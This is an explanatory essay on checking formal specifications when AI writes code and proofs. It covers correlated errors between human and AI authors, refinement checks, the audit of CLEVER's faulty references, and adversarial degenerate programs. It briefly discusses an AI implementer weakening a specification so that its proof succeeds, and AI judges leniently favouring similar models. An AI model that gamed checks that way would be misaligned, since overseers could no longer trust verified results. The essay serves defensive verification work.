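Suppose a courier company wants software that adds a surcharge to parcels over 20 kg. One author writes weight ≥ 20 and the other writes weight > 20. The two specifications disagree about a parcel of exactly 20 kg, which exposes the mistake. If both had written ≥, the specifications would have matched, and a valid proof would have confirmed code that wrongly adds the surcharge to that parcel.

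Comparing two specifications can reveal errors even when both are wrong. For example, if one author writes ≥ 20 and the other takes the limit to be in pounds, the specifications disagree about every parcel between about 9 and 20 kg. The comparison misses an error only when both specifications are wrong in the same way.

Two authors' errors are statistically independent if knowing that one author got a requirement wrong doesn't change the probability that the other did. If each author gets 10% of requirements wrong and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them.

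The correlation ρ measures how far the authors are from independence. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err on the same requirements. When both have the same error rate p,

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two authors each get a fraction p of requirements wrong and their errors are independent, both are wrong on p² of the requirements. If they always err together, this rises to its maximum, p, an increase of p(1 − p). The correlation ρ is the share of that increase that occurs, so both are wrong on p² + ρp(1 − p) of the requirements. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, that is 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 3.7%.

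| Correlation | Both authors wrong | Share of one author's mistakes that the other avoids |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

So a second author is useful even at a correlation of 0.6. But an owner who assumes the two authors' errors are independent, and so expects 1% of requirements to be wrong in both specifications, could have more than six times as many.

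### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In multi-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. The method's promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the classic test of that assumption.

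Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same requirements for an anti-missile system. The program had to check 15 conditions on a set of radar echoes, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson required each program to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that a common set wouldn't filter out common faults. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the 241 outputs from each run with those of a trusted reference program.

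Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of these. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, about 126 such cases would have been expected. The excess is about 100 standard deviations ((1,255 − 126) / √126 ≈ 100), so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

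About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student remembered only one of these cases. The student with the most real-time programming experience also shared several faults with others.

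Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. This alone can produce a substantial correlation between authors' errors. Suppose that 10 requirements out of 100 are hard, and that each of two authors, working independently, gets a random six of the hard ones and four of the other 90 wrong. Each has an error rate of 10%, but on average they are both wrong on 10 × 0.6² + 90 × (4/90)² ≈ 3.8 requirements, instead of the one we would expect if hard requirements didn't overlap. Their errors have a correlation of about 0.3. Removing this kind of shared error requires authors who find different things hard, so keeping authors apart isn't enough.

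Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment for years. The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis and three of his former students objected that the experiment's participants had worked without a disciplined process, that the acceptance test was too small, and that the problem left little room for diverse solutions. They pointed to their own study of six programs in six languages, where 82 faults were removed before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

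Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that what matters is whether programs fail on the same input, and that quite different faults can cause this. They found no sign that their critics had tested for it. They also noted that the critics' 64-page specification had prescribed many of the algorithms, so the programs had little chance to differ. The reply gives one side of a dispute and deserves some caution, but its best evidence came partly from one of the critics, John Kelly. He belonged to a NASA-led group that tested 20 programs from four universities for *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, that group reached the same conclusion they had.

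Their claim was also narrower than their critics suggested. They rejected independence for one problem and did not say that writing several versions is useless. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs, because failures at that level are too rare to count.

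### Errors that language models share

Language models have made it easy to produce a second specification, but models often learn from similar data and might therefore make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would have given 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

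More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a different measure:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show, so two good models don't count as similar merely because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues compared models from different developers and found that κ rose with the models' ability. Both studies used multiple-choice questions, and answering those is very different from writing a postcondition. The models they tested are also now old.

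*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three newer models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on picking the better of two responses. They were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With an error rate of 8%, the formula above implies that two such models would both be wrong on about 4.8% of items, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. Two wrong models always agreed because there were only two possible answers. Adjusting for how hard weaker models found each item barely changed the correlation, so ordinary difficulty doesn't seem to explain it, though items that are hard only for strong models might.

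The closest comparison for writing code is *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), which repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI. It gave the original requirements to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance test. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against an expected 115. The most common error was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two differ when the points form an obtuse triangle.

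Ron and colleagues also found that voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that improvement comes from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting is good at removing mistakes that only one author makes, but it can't remove a mistake that the majority shares.

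Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar result on 224 programming-contest problems with 12 models. Majority voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and only 24% when the same model wrote all five. The programs failed together more often on edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of what a problem allows. This is a problem for specifications, because many of their mistakes are in preconditions and boundaries.

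Adding more models also has a limit. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predict about 2%, so pairwise figures can make a large panel look safer than it is. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a universal failure. But no method of choosing among the models' answers could have been right on those problems, and a panel of AI specification authors would have the same limitation.

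### Making the second author different

Changing the model is the easiest step and clearly better than running the same model twice. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt. But the fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that they make different errors. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by only 2 to 7 percentage points after adjusting for other factors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection.

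Pairing a strong model with a weak one greatly lowers the correlation between their errors, but only modestly reduces how often both are wrong. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight model was only 0.07, but the small models were wrong about 34% of the time. At roughly those rates, the pair would both be wrong on 3.6% of items, compared with 4.8% for two frontier models. They would also disagree on about 35% of items instead of 6%, so an owner would have to settle more than five times as many disagreements.

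Using a different formal language gives limited protection against shared errors. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment by Kelly and Avizienis, in which one person wrote the specifications in three languages, and call its independence "syntactic only". In Ron and colleagues' study, 146 pairs of programs in different languages had failures to compare, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. An author who believes that the surcharge starts at exactly 20 kg will write that into both a Dafny specification and a Lean one.

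Changing languages should still help with slips and misunderstandings of the notation. One of Knight and Leveson's students typed `y[i]` where `y[j]` was needed, and the program failed 1,297 times. A second author is unlikely to make that slip in the same place, and even less likely to make it in a language that describes lists differently. An author working in a second language also has to restate every clause instead of copying it. But the owner then needs a trustworthy way to compare specifications in different languages.

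When an AI writes the code and proof, a human is probably the best choice to write the specification, though there is little direct evidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. This suggests that people's errors differ more than models' errors do, but the paper doesn't give the correlation between a person and a model. Both the students in 1986 and the agents in 2026 had trouble with the geometry, so some requirements may be hard for both people and AI.

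The human author can also easily lose their independence. Someone who starts from an AI draft may accept its reading of "over 20 kg" without noticing that the phrase could be read another way. To count as a second author, the person has to write at least the preconditions, boundaries and main postconditions before seeing the AI's version. They can also ask the courier company what it meant, which may help more than any difference between their thinking and the AI's.

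### When the document misleads everyone

Using a different model, language or kind of author does little good if every author works from the same faulty document. Suppose a shop's written policy gives a discount to "customers with more than five orders in the past year". Two authors take this to mean the past 12 months, but the shop meant its last financial year. Their specifications agree and are both wrong, even though neither author reasoned badly.

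Ambiguity is easiest to catch when readers are evenly divided. If half of all authors would choose the wrong reading, two independent authors disagree half the time. If 90% would choose it, the two disagree only 18% of the time and are both wrong 81% of the time. Ambiguity is therefore most dangerous when the wrong reading seems so natural that hardly anyone notices another.

It can also be hard to tell whether an error comes from the document or its readers. An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in Knight and Leveson's requirements, and they rewrote the document before using it. They believed that none of the common faults in 1986 came from ambiguity. Forty years later, Ron and colleagues traced some failures to an ambiguity in the same document. It doesn't specify whether to compare the interior angle at a point or the complementary one, and near the threshold, the required rounding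 makes the two comparisons give different answers. The students' mistake with cosines was very similar, but Knight and Leveson blamed it on a poor understanding of numerical analysis. Even if they were right, a clearer instruction might have prevented it.

Clear documents don't remove shared errors either. Nogueira and colleagues chose contest problems partly because they have precise requirements and a single correct answer, but the models still failed together.

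The best defence against a misleading document is to give the authors different source material. For the discount, one author could work from the written policy and the other from last year's invoices or a conversation with the manager who introduced it. The invoices would show that a customer whose six orders fell within 12 months but in two financial years got no discount, which would distinguish the two readings of the policy.

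Using different sources has its own problems. Old invoices may record a billing error that the new software is supposed to fix. Two sources may also repeat the same mistake, as when a training manual copies its wording from the policy. Some disagreements will come from outdated sources, which takes up the owner's time without revealing any error by the authors. Still, using different sources is the only one of the four changes that can reveal a mistake in the request itself, so it is worth the effort for the most important requirements.

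### Whether a second AI can own the specification

Owning a specification is a bigger job than writing a second one, but a second AI could reasonably be the owner. If it isn't rewarded when the proof succeeds, it has no reason to weaken the specification. It will also avoid some of the implementer's misreadings, about 40% at the correlation and error rate that Hossain and colleagues measured for frontier models. A person with a long list of requirements and little time might not do better.

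The case against an AI owner is that it may be unable to settle a disagreement with the implementer. Comparing the two AIs' specifications can show that they treat a 20 kg parcel differently, but the right answer depends on what the courier company wants. An AI owner without access to the company has to guess, and a similar implementer may well have already made the same guess. An AI owner might also be too lenient when the implementer proposes a change. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. They studied answers to exam questions, so it is only a plausible inference that the same bias would affect proposals to drop a postcondition.

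These objections are weakest when something outside both AIs can prove the specification's owner wrong. Running software could do this for Specula, and OpenSSH did it at secunet. An AI can reasonably own a specification when such a test exists and mistakes are easy to correct. For new software with no such test, a second AI should write a competing specification, and a person should choose between the two.

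The studies above measured errors in answers, judgements and code, and errors in specifications may be different. Hossain and colleagues recommend estimating shared errors from a small set of trusted examples, and an owner could do this with requirements whose meaning is already settled. A small set gives only a rough estimate. If both authors are wrong on 4 of 100 requirements, the true rate could be from about 1% to 10%.

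Suppose two frontier models write specifications for 200 requirements and are as accurate and as correlated as in Hossain and colleagues' tests. They would disagree on about 13 requirements, which a person could settle in an afternoon. Both would be wrong on another nine or ten, and if they made the same mistakes, comparing their specifications would reveal none of them. The person should therefore also check some requirements on which the models agree, starting with boundaries and phrases that seem unambiguous.

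## Checking whether two specifications agree

Two specifications agree if they accept the same implementations. A syntactic comparison like Comparator's would reject nearly every pair, because even authors who understand a request in the same way will rarely write the same formulas.

### Refinement

Let P1 and Q1 be the precondition and postcondition of specification 1, and P2 and Q2 those of specification 2. Specification 1 refines specification 2 when both of these hold for every input and output:

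P2 → P1

P2 ∧ Q1 → Q2

The first condition means that specification 1 allows every input that specification 2 allows. The second means that, on those inputs, specification 2 permits every output that specification 1 permits. The second condition includes P2 because specification 2 requires nothing of a program on inputs that don't satisfy its precondition.

Any program that meets specification 1 then also meets specification 2. If an input satisfies P2, it also satisfies P1 by the first condition, so the program must produce an output that satisfies Q1. That output also satisfies Q2 by the second condition.

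Two specifications are equivalent when each refines the other. Their preconditions then allow the same inputs, and their postconditions permit the same outputs for each of those inputs. The postconditions can differ in any way on inputs that the preconditions exclude.

An SMT solver can check refinement by looking for a counterexample, which is an input and output that make one of these formulas true:

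P2 ∧ ¬P1

P2 ∧ Q1 ∧ ¬Q2

If the solver finds values that make either formula true, refinement fails, and those values show where. If it proves that neither formula can be true, refinement holds. It may also stop without an answer, which leaves it unknown whether refinement holds.

*Having Fun in Learning Formal Specifications* (Prasetya, Leek and colleagues, 2019) describes FormalZ, a game for computer science students that includes a check of this kind. The student reads a description in English, such as one asking for the greatest element of a non-empty array, and writes a precondition and a postcondition. FormalZ compares them with the teacher's using the solver Z3, with random values as a fallback, and reports whether the student's answer is too strong or too weak. A stronger postcondition makes a specification more demanding, but a stronger precondition makes it less demanding, because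 the program has fewer inputs to handle.

### Three specifications of the maximum

Suppose three authors specify the maximum of a list of integers, with result m.

| Specification | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Full | the list is not empty | m is at least every element, and m is in the list |
| Sorted | none | m is 0 if the list is empty, and otherwise the last element of the list after sorting it in increasing order |
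| Loose | the list is not empty | m is at least every element |

The sorted specification refines the full one. It has no precondition, so it allows every non-empty list. Sorting only rearranges the elements, so the last element of the sorted list is also in the original list, and no element is larger. The full specification doesn't refine the sorted one, because a program written to the full specification may crash on the empty list or return −1, while the sorted specification requires 0.

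The full specification refines the loose one because their preconditions match and the full postcondition contains the loose postcondition as its first half. The loose specification doesn't refine the full one, because for any non-empty list it permits answers that the full one rules out, such as 8 for the list containing only 7.

The sorted specification therefore also refines the loose one. Both conditions fail in the other direction, one on the empty list and the other on the list containing only 7.

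The sorted specification would become equivalent to the full one if its author added the precondition that the list is not empty. The remaining step is to show that the full postcondition implies the sorted one. It does, because the full postcondition allows only one answer, the last element of the sorted list.

In some pairs, neither specification refines the other. For example, a fourth author might copy the sorted specification but require −1 instead of 0 for the empty list. The two specifications then conflict on that input, although both refine the full specification.

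Refinement measures how much a specification demands, not whether it is faithful. The sorted specification demands the most of the three in the table, but an owner worried about someone mistaking 0 for a real maximum would still reject it.

Refinement also shows which proofs a change to a specification could break. Only the implementer's proofs are at risk if the new version refines the old one, and only the callers' proofs are at risk if the old version refines the new one.

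### CLEVER's equivalence proofs

Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, made equivalence the basis of a benchmark. It has 161 programming problems from HumanEval, a well-known set of Python exercises, and for each one a person wrote a reference specification in Lean. The AI model being tested has four tasks:

1. It reads the problem in English and writes its own specification, without seeing the reference.
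2. It proves that its specification is equivalent to the reference.
3. It writes an implementation.
4. It proves that the implementation meets the reference.

The last step uses the reference instead of the model's own specification, so the model can't make that proof easier by asking for less. The theorem in the second step has this form, where S is the model's specification, R the reference, f any implementation and x any input:

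∀f. (∀x. S(f, x)) ↔ (∀x. R(f, x))

In 2025 the best models completed all four steps on one problem out of 161.

*VERINA* (2025), another Lean benchmark, objects that a developer who already had a sound and complete reference would use it and gain little from generating a second one. This is a fair criticism of CLEVER as a model of everyday work, but it doesn't apply when two people write specifications and nobody yet trusts either specification. CLEVER's own references also turned out to be less trustworthy than CLEVER assumed.

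### The audit of CLEVER

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three AI agents on the whole benchmark, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. An agent that couldn't prove two specifications equivalent had to report that it had simply failed, that one of them was wrong, or that both were reasonable readings of the English. It had to support either of the last two answers with arguments. Sosso and colleagues then merged the results of Claude's runs and checked them by hand.

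| Problems | Finding |
|---|---|
| 80 | The reference is arguably wrong |
| 1 | A definition that both specifications use is wrong |
| 13 | The reference is sound, but the English allows other readings and no specification by Claude matched it |
| 65 | The reference is sound, and Claude proved at least one specification equivalent to it |
| 2 | Claude produced no valid specification |

CLEVER reviewed all 80 findings against its references and accepted every one, so the figure is unusually reliable. As a further check, GPT-5.4 and Kimi between them attributed the fault to the reference in 77 of the 81 faulty cases.

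Of the 80 faulty references, 48 had errors in the Lean encoding, such as missing parentheses or an "and" where the author needed an "if". Most of the others misstated the problem. One specifies the smallest prime instead of the largest, and another describes decrypting a message instead of encrypting it.

Problem 72 shows how hard such mistakes are to see. The program should return true exactly when a list reads the same in both directions and its sum is at most w. The reference has four clauses:

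- If the result is true, the list reads the same in both directions.
- If the result is true, the sum is at most w.
- If the list doesn't read the same in both directions, the result is false.
- If the sum exceeds w, the result is false.

None of the four clauses requires the result to be true, so a program that always returns false satisfies them all. For the list containing only 1 and a limit of 5, the right answer is true, but the reference specification also permits false. Thakur and colleagues present these clauses in their paper as an example of good practice. They also show a version to avoid, on the grounds that a model can copy it straight into code. That version is the correct one, because it makes the result true exactly when both conditions hold.

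Their annotators spent about 25 minutes writing each reference and another 15 reviewing each other's, so a quick second look isn't enough. An owner might do better than 50%, because the annotators were translating other people's exercises and had to avoid formulas that a program could copy. But the result weakens the idea that a specification is safe once two people have read it.

Proving code correct exposed far fewer of these errors than comparing specifications did. Claude proved implementations correct against 34 of the 81 faulty entries, including 13 of the 17 whose type of error suggests a weakened specification. An earlier project that tested the references on generated inputs flagged only 18 of the 81.

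### Valid specifications that CLEVER rejects

Sosso and colleagues call a generated specification valid if the comparison found it to be a reasonable reading of the English, and accepted if the agent proved it equivalent to the reference. These are the problems on which each agent succeeded in at least one run:

| Model | Valid, of 161 | Accepted, of 161 | Valid, of 80 with sound references | Accepted, of the same 80 |
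|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 159 (98.8%) | 67 (41.6%) | 78 | 65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 (93.2%) | 60 (37.3%) | 73 | 58 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 140 (87.0%) | 46 (28.6%) | 63 | 44 |

The "valid" columns are weaker evidence than the 80 faulty references because the agents judged validity themselves. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's work, but the CLEVER team didn't review the agents' judgements.

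Most of the gap comes from faulty references, and most of the rest comes from problems with more than one sensible specification. In problem 30, for instance, the reference accepts the output list in any order, while the generated specifications require it to keep the input's order. About half of the differences the audit classified (73 of 142) involve edge-case inputs, such as empty lists and negative numbers.

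With better instructions, Claude wrote more valid specifications, but slightly fewer were accepted. Sosso and colleagues then asked it to write a specification for every reasonable reading of the 105 problems it hadn't matched in its second run. It wrote 290 specifications, and 15 of them, on 11 problems, were equivalent to the reference. This low rate suggests that guessing which reading a particular author had in mind is mostly luck. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out that an ambiguous sentence may have no single correct translation into logic. A benchmark has to score a mismatch caused by this kind of ambiguity as a failure, but the mismatch is useful to an owner because it reveals a choice that the request left open.

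### Empty agreement

CLEVER's theorem compares the implementations that two specifications accept, so it treats any two specifications that no program can meet as equivalent, even if their requirements differ.

Suppose two authors each specify a program that returns the maximum of a list. Both forget to exclude the empty list, and one asks for the minimum by mistake. No program can return an element of an empty list, so no program satisfies either specification, and Lean will accept a proof that the two are equivalent. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind during the audit.

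The refinement conditions compare outputs for each input, so they detect that this pair disagrees on the list 1, 2, where one specification requires 2 and the other requires 1. But they don't detect when both specifications are vacuous. If both authors wrote a precondition that no list satisfies, such as one requiring a negative length, then P2 is always false and both conditions hold whatever the postconditions require.

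Each specification needs two checks before the comparison. The first is to find an input that the precondition allows, which shows that the specification isn't vacuous. The second is to show that every allowed input has at least one acceptable output. Sosso and colleagues suggest proving an implementation correct against each specification. This covers the second check but not the first, because every program satisfies a vacuous specification.

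### When no proof turns up

A proof or a counterexample settles whether the two formulas are equivalent. A failed search for a proof does not, because the prover may have been too weak to find one. A verifier can reject correct code for the same reason.

In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote specifications by hand for all 164 HumanEval problems in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and had six AI models write their own. They then screened both sets on inputs paired with right and wrong outputs. For 29 problems, a human specification and an AI one both passed. An AI prover proved the two equivalent for nine of those problems (31.0%).

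The 69% of pairs that the prover did not prove equivalent do not necessarily differ. For three of these pairs, the prover proved only one direction of the equivalence, but the researchers inspected them by hand and judged all three equivalent. So by their judgment at least 12 of the 29 pairs agree, and the status of the other 17 is unknown. Even on the easier task of showing that a human-written specification accepts all the right outputs in its tests, the best prover in the study succeeded for only 50 of the 164 problems.

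How much a failure reveals depends on the prover's strength. Let q be the probability, before any attempt, that two specifications are equivalent, and p the chance that the prover finds a proof if they are. It can never prove a false equivalence, so after a failure

P(equivalent | no proof) = q(1 − p) / (q(1 − p) + 1 − q)

If q is 50% and the prover finds 30% of the proofs that exist, failing to find a proof lowers the probability of equivalence only to 41%. If the prover finds 95% of them, failing lowers it to about 5%. Provers have improved a great deal. In Claude's first run on CLEVER, only four of the 161 comparisons ended without a proof or a diagnosis, though Claude had an hour for each comparison and the Rocq prover had three attempts.

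A checking tool should look for both a proof and a counterexample, and report "undecided" as a separate result when it finds neither. An owner who treats "undecided" as "different" will waste time on specifications that already agree.

### Proofs of equivalence that prove too much

A proof that two specifications are equivalent can also succeed when they mean different things. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in mathematics, where researchers compare an AI's Lean statement of a theorem with a trusted one. Lean's library contains proofs that 5 is prime and that the square root of 2 is irrational. Both statements are true, so each implies the other, which makes them logically equivalent. A prover can establish the equivalence by proving each statement separately.

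A stronger prover can prove more unrelated pairs equivalent in this way. When the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol for any proof that compiled, it proved that each statement implied the other in about two in five of 104 pairs with different meanings.

Comparing program specifications runs into the same problem if the comparison is about one finished program. For example, a correct maximum function meets both the full specification and the loose one. The two theorems that state this are both true, so a prover can show that they are equivalent, even though the specifications differ. CLEVER avoids this by comparing the specifications over every possible implementation f, including those that return 8 for the list containing only 7.

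SemantEq's remedy is to restrict the proof. Each statement has to turn into the other through a chain of permitted steps:

- rearranging the logic
- rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library
- changing variables
- weakening the statement, for example by dropping one of its claims

An auditing program reads the finished proof and rejects it if the proof doesn't depend on the starting statement. Of 407 pairs of specifications that meant the same thing, the audit accepted GPT-5.6 Sol's proofs for 330 (81.1%) under the best of four prompts. It accepted none of the 104 mismatched pairs.

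That leaves 77 equivalent pairs that the method rejected. In 57 of them, the model had a proof that compiled but failed the audit, and in the other 20 it had no working proof in at least one direction. More computing time may not help. SemantEq also has a search program that uses no AI, and giving it almost nine times as much computing time added at most three pairs. Li and colleagues therefore say that a rejection doesn't mean the statements differ.

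The researchers' accuracy figures depend partly on their own relabelling. They changed 102 labels in the main test set from equivalent to non-equivalent, and 88 of those pairs came up for review because the researchers' own tools had failed to certify them. People made every final decision, but choosing labels for review this way can only raise the measured recall. The search program found 51.4% of the equivalent pairs on the published labels and 65.6% on the revised ones, and it beat the older method on both.

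### Comparing several translations at once

A team without a reference can have AI models translate the same sentence into logic several times and compare the translations. The simplest way to choose among them is a majority vote, in which a solver groups the logically equivalent translations and the team takes one from the largest group.

*Safe Autoformalization* (2026) tested this on safety properties for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. In five of the 20 cases that experts judged (25%), the majority's choice was unsafe, meaning too weak to guarantee what the sentence intended. A system could satisfy that formal property and still violate the requirement. With only 20 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

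The vote fails because it treats translations only as the same or different. If four translations omit a condition and three include it, the weaker version wins. The paper's method tracks which translations entail which others and asks an oracle about each entailment separately. It made no unsafe choices in the same 20 cases. When the researchers kept the same oracle but asked one overall question about each translation, 25% of the choices were unsafe again, and in another 30% of cases the method rejected every translation. Small questions about the difference between two translations seem much easier to answer correctly than a single question about whether a translation is right.

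The better method still made unsafe choices on another 152 statements. The researchers confirmed three, but they inspected only the choices that an AI judge had flagged, so there may be more.

*NeuroSTAR* (2026) instead uses disagreements to steer several AI generators towards a common answer. Each generator translates a sentence into a logic for sequences of events, and the system works out how the meanings of the resulting formulas differ. It reached 96.4% accuracy on one strict benchmark and 100% on another. But the researchers had first removed 48% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies, so these figures describe performance on sentences with a clear meaning. Ordinary requirements haven't been filtered this way, and pushing the generators to agree on an ambiguous one could hide a disagreement that the owner needs to see.

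Comparing specifications cannot detect a misreading that every author shares. In the audit of CLEVER, three accepted specifications made the same mistake as the reference specification. For example, a GPT-5.4 specification reproduced an error in problem 95 that became apparent only after the agent saw some test cases.

### Different vocabularies

Logical comparison requires both specifications to use the same symbols. Suppose one person writes the courier company's surcharge rule as `weight_kg > 20` and another writes it as `grams > 20000`. A solver will treat these as unrelated variables and report a difference. Somebody has to state that `grams` equals 1,000 times `weight_kg` before the two rules can match.

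The added equation is part of the trusted base. Suppose the second author thought the limit was in pounds and wrote `weight > 20`. Someone who matches fields by name will equate `weight` with `weight_kg`. The specifications then become identical, and the comparison misses an error it would have caught if the units had been written out.

Larger vocabularies are harder to match. NeuroSTAR found that the main obstacle in formalizing driving law was a gap in the vocabulary of atomic propositions, the basic facts used to build the formulas. Two authors might agree about when a driver may overtake and still write formulas that no tool can compare, because one has a proposition for overtaking and the other describes positions and speeds.

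CLEVER avoids this by giving the model the input and output types in advance. But the supplied types and definitions can themselves be wrong. In one problem, the task is to find a root of a polynomial and the result must be a fraction, but some of the allowed polynomials have no root that is a fraction. In another, two agents proved the specifications equivalent because both specifications used the same faulty definition from the benchmark.

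A sensible compromise is for the owner to fix the inputs, outputs and their units, and for each author to define everything else. Each author should define "heavy parcel", because they are likely to disagree about what it means.

### Turning a disagreement into a question

Most owners can't choose between two formulas, but they can usually decide a specific case. When a refinement check fails, the counterexample gives them one. FormalZ presents such cases in a game where students defend a computer against corrupted data. If a student's condition permits a value that the teacher's excludes, a piece of bad data gets past the student's scanner. If it excludes a value that the teacher's permits, the scanner marks a piece of good data. The 26 students who tried an early version were positive about its feedback on average, but quite a few found it unclear.

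If the two specifications have different preconditions, the owner has to decide whether an input can occur and who is responsible for it. If their postconditions differ, the owner has to decide whether an output is acceptable.

| Specifications | Separating case | Question for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Full and sorted maximum | empty list | Can the list be empty? If so, what should the program return? |
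| Full and loose maximum | list 7, output 8 | If the only number is 7, may the program return 8? |
| `weight > 20` and `weight ≥ 20` | 20 kg exactly | Does a parcel of exactly 20 kg carry the surcharge? |
| Problem 72 and its reference | list 1, limit 5, output false | May the program answer "no" for this list? |

Solvers often return awkward examples, such as a list of 40 large numbers, so the tool should search for a smaller example before asking the owner which answer is right. It should not show who wrote which specification. It should also let the owner answer "neither", because two authors may disagree about whether the biggest move in 3, −8, 5 is 5 or 8 when the owner wants −8.

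One ruling rarely resolves every difference, so after each one the specification writers correct their specifications and the solver searches for another difference, until it proves that none remains or stops without an answer. The rulings are worth keeping as tests because they record the owner's intentions independently of either writer's formulas.

The implementer doesn't always have to wait for the answers. Any two specifications can be combined into one that refines both:

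precondition: P1 ∨ P2

postcondition: (P1 → Q1) ∧ (P2 → Q2)

Code proved against the combined specification meets both originals, so it will be correct whichever one the owner chooses. Combining the full and loose specifications of the maximum gives a specification equivalent to the full one. When one author wants 0 for the empty list and the other wants −1, no program can meet the combined specification, because it would have to return both values. Work then has to stop until the owner decides.

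## Searching for wrong programs that a specification accepts

An owner with only one specification can't compare it with another, but can still test it. The owner asks an adversary, human or AI, to write a program that passes the verifier but does the wrong thing. If the adversary succeeds, the specification has a gap, and the program shows where it is.

Suppose the owner of `Maximum` forgets the clause that makes the result an element of the list. An adversary could submit this:

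```
method Maximum(xs: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |xs| > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |xs| ==> xs[k] <= m
{
  m := 0;
  var n := 0;
  while n < |xs|
    invariant 0 <= n <= |xs|
    invariant 0 <= m
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < n ==> xs[k] <= m
  {
    if xs[n] >= 0 { m := m + xs[n]; } else { m := m - xs[n]; }
    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

The program sums the absolute values of the elements. The total never falls as the loop runs, and after each pass it is at least as large as the element just added, so the postcondition holds. For 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 the program returns 14. It correctly returns 7 for the list containing only 7, so a test on that list would miss the problem.

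A degenerate implementation is a program that satisfies the specification without doing the intended work. Many ignore their input, like Tan's program that returned zero for the cowbell problem. A program that always returns false would have exposed the faulty reference for CLEVER's problem 72.

The owner can judge the result without reading any logic, by deciding whether 14 is an acceptable maximum of 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. The owner doesn't have to trust the adversary either, because the verifier confirms that the program meets the specification and anyone can run the program. An AI reviewer's opinion that a specification "looks complete" can't be checked this way. Showing that the output is wrong still requires a standard other than the specification, such as the owner's judgement, a set of tests or an existing program.

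### When several outputs are allowed

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, use an existing program as the standard. Their tool takes a verified Dafny method and tries to establish whether its specification permits any other behaviour. For each input x that satisfies the precondition, let A(x) be the set of outputs that the postcondition permits. They then define four kinds of specification:

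- **Strong:** at least one input satisfies the precondition, and A(x) contains exactly one output for every such input.
- **Weak:** A(x) contains more than one output for some input that satisfies the precondition.
- **Vacuous:** no input satisfies the precondition.
- **Infeasible:** A(x) is empty for some input that satisfies the precondition.

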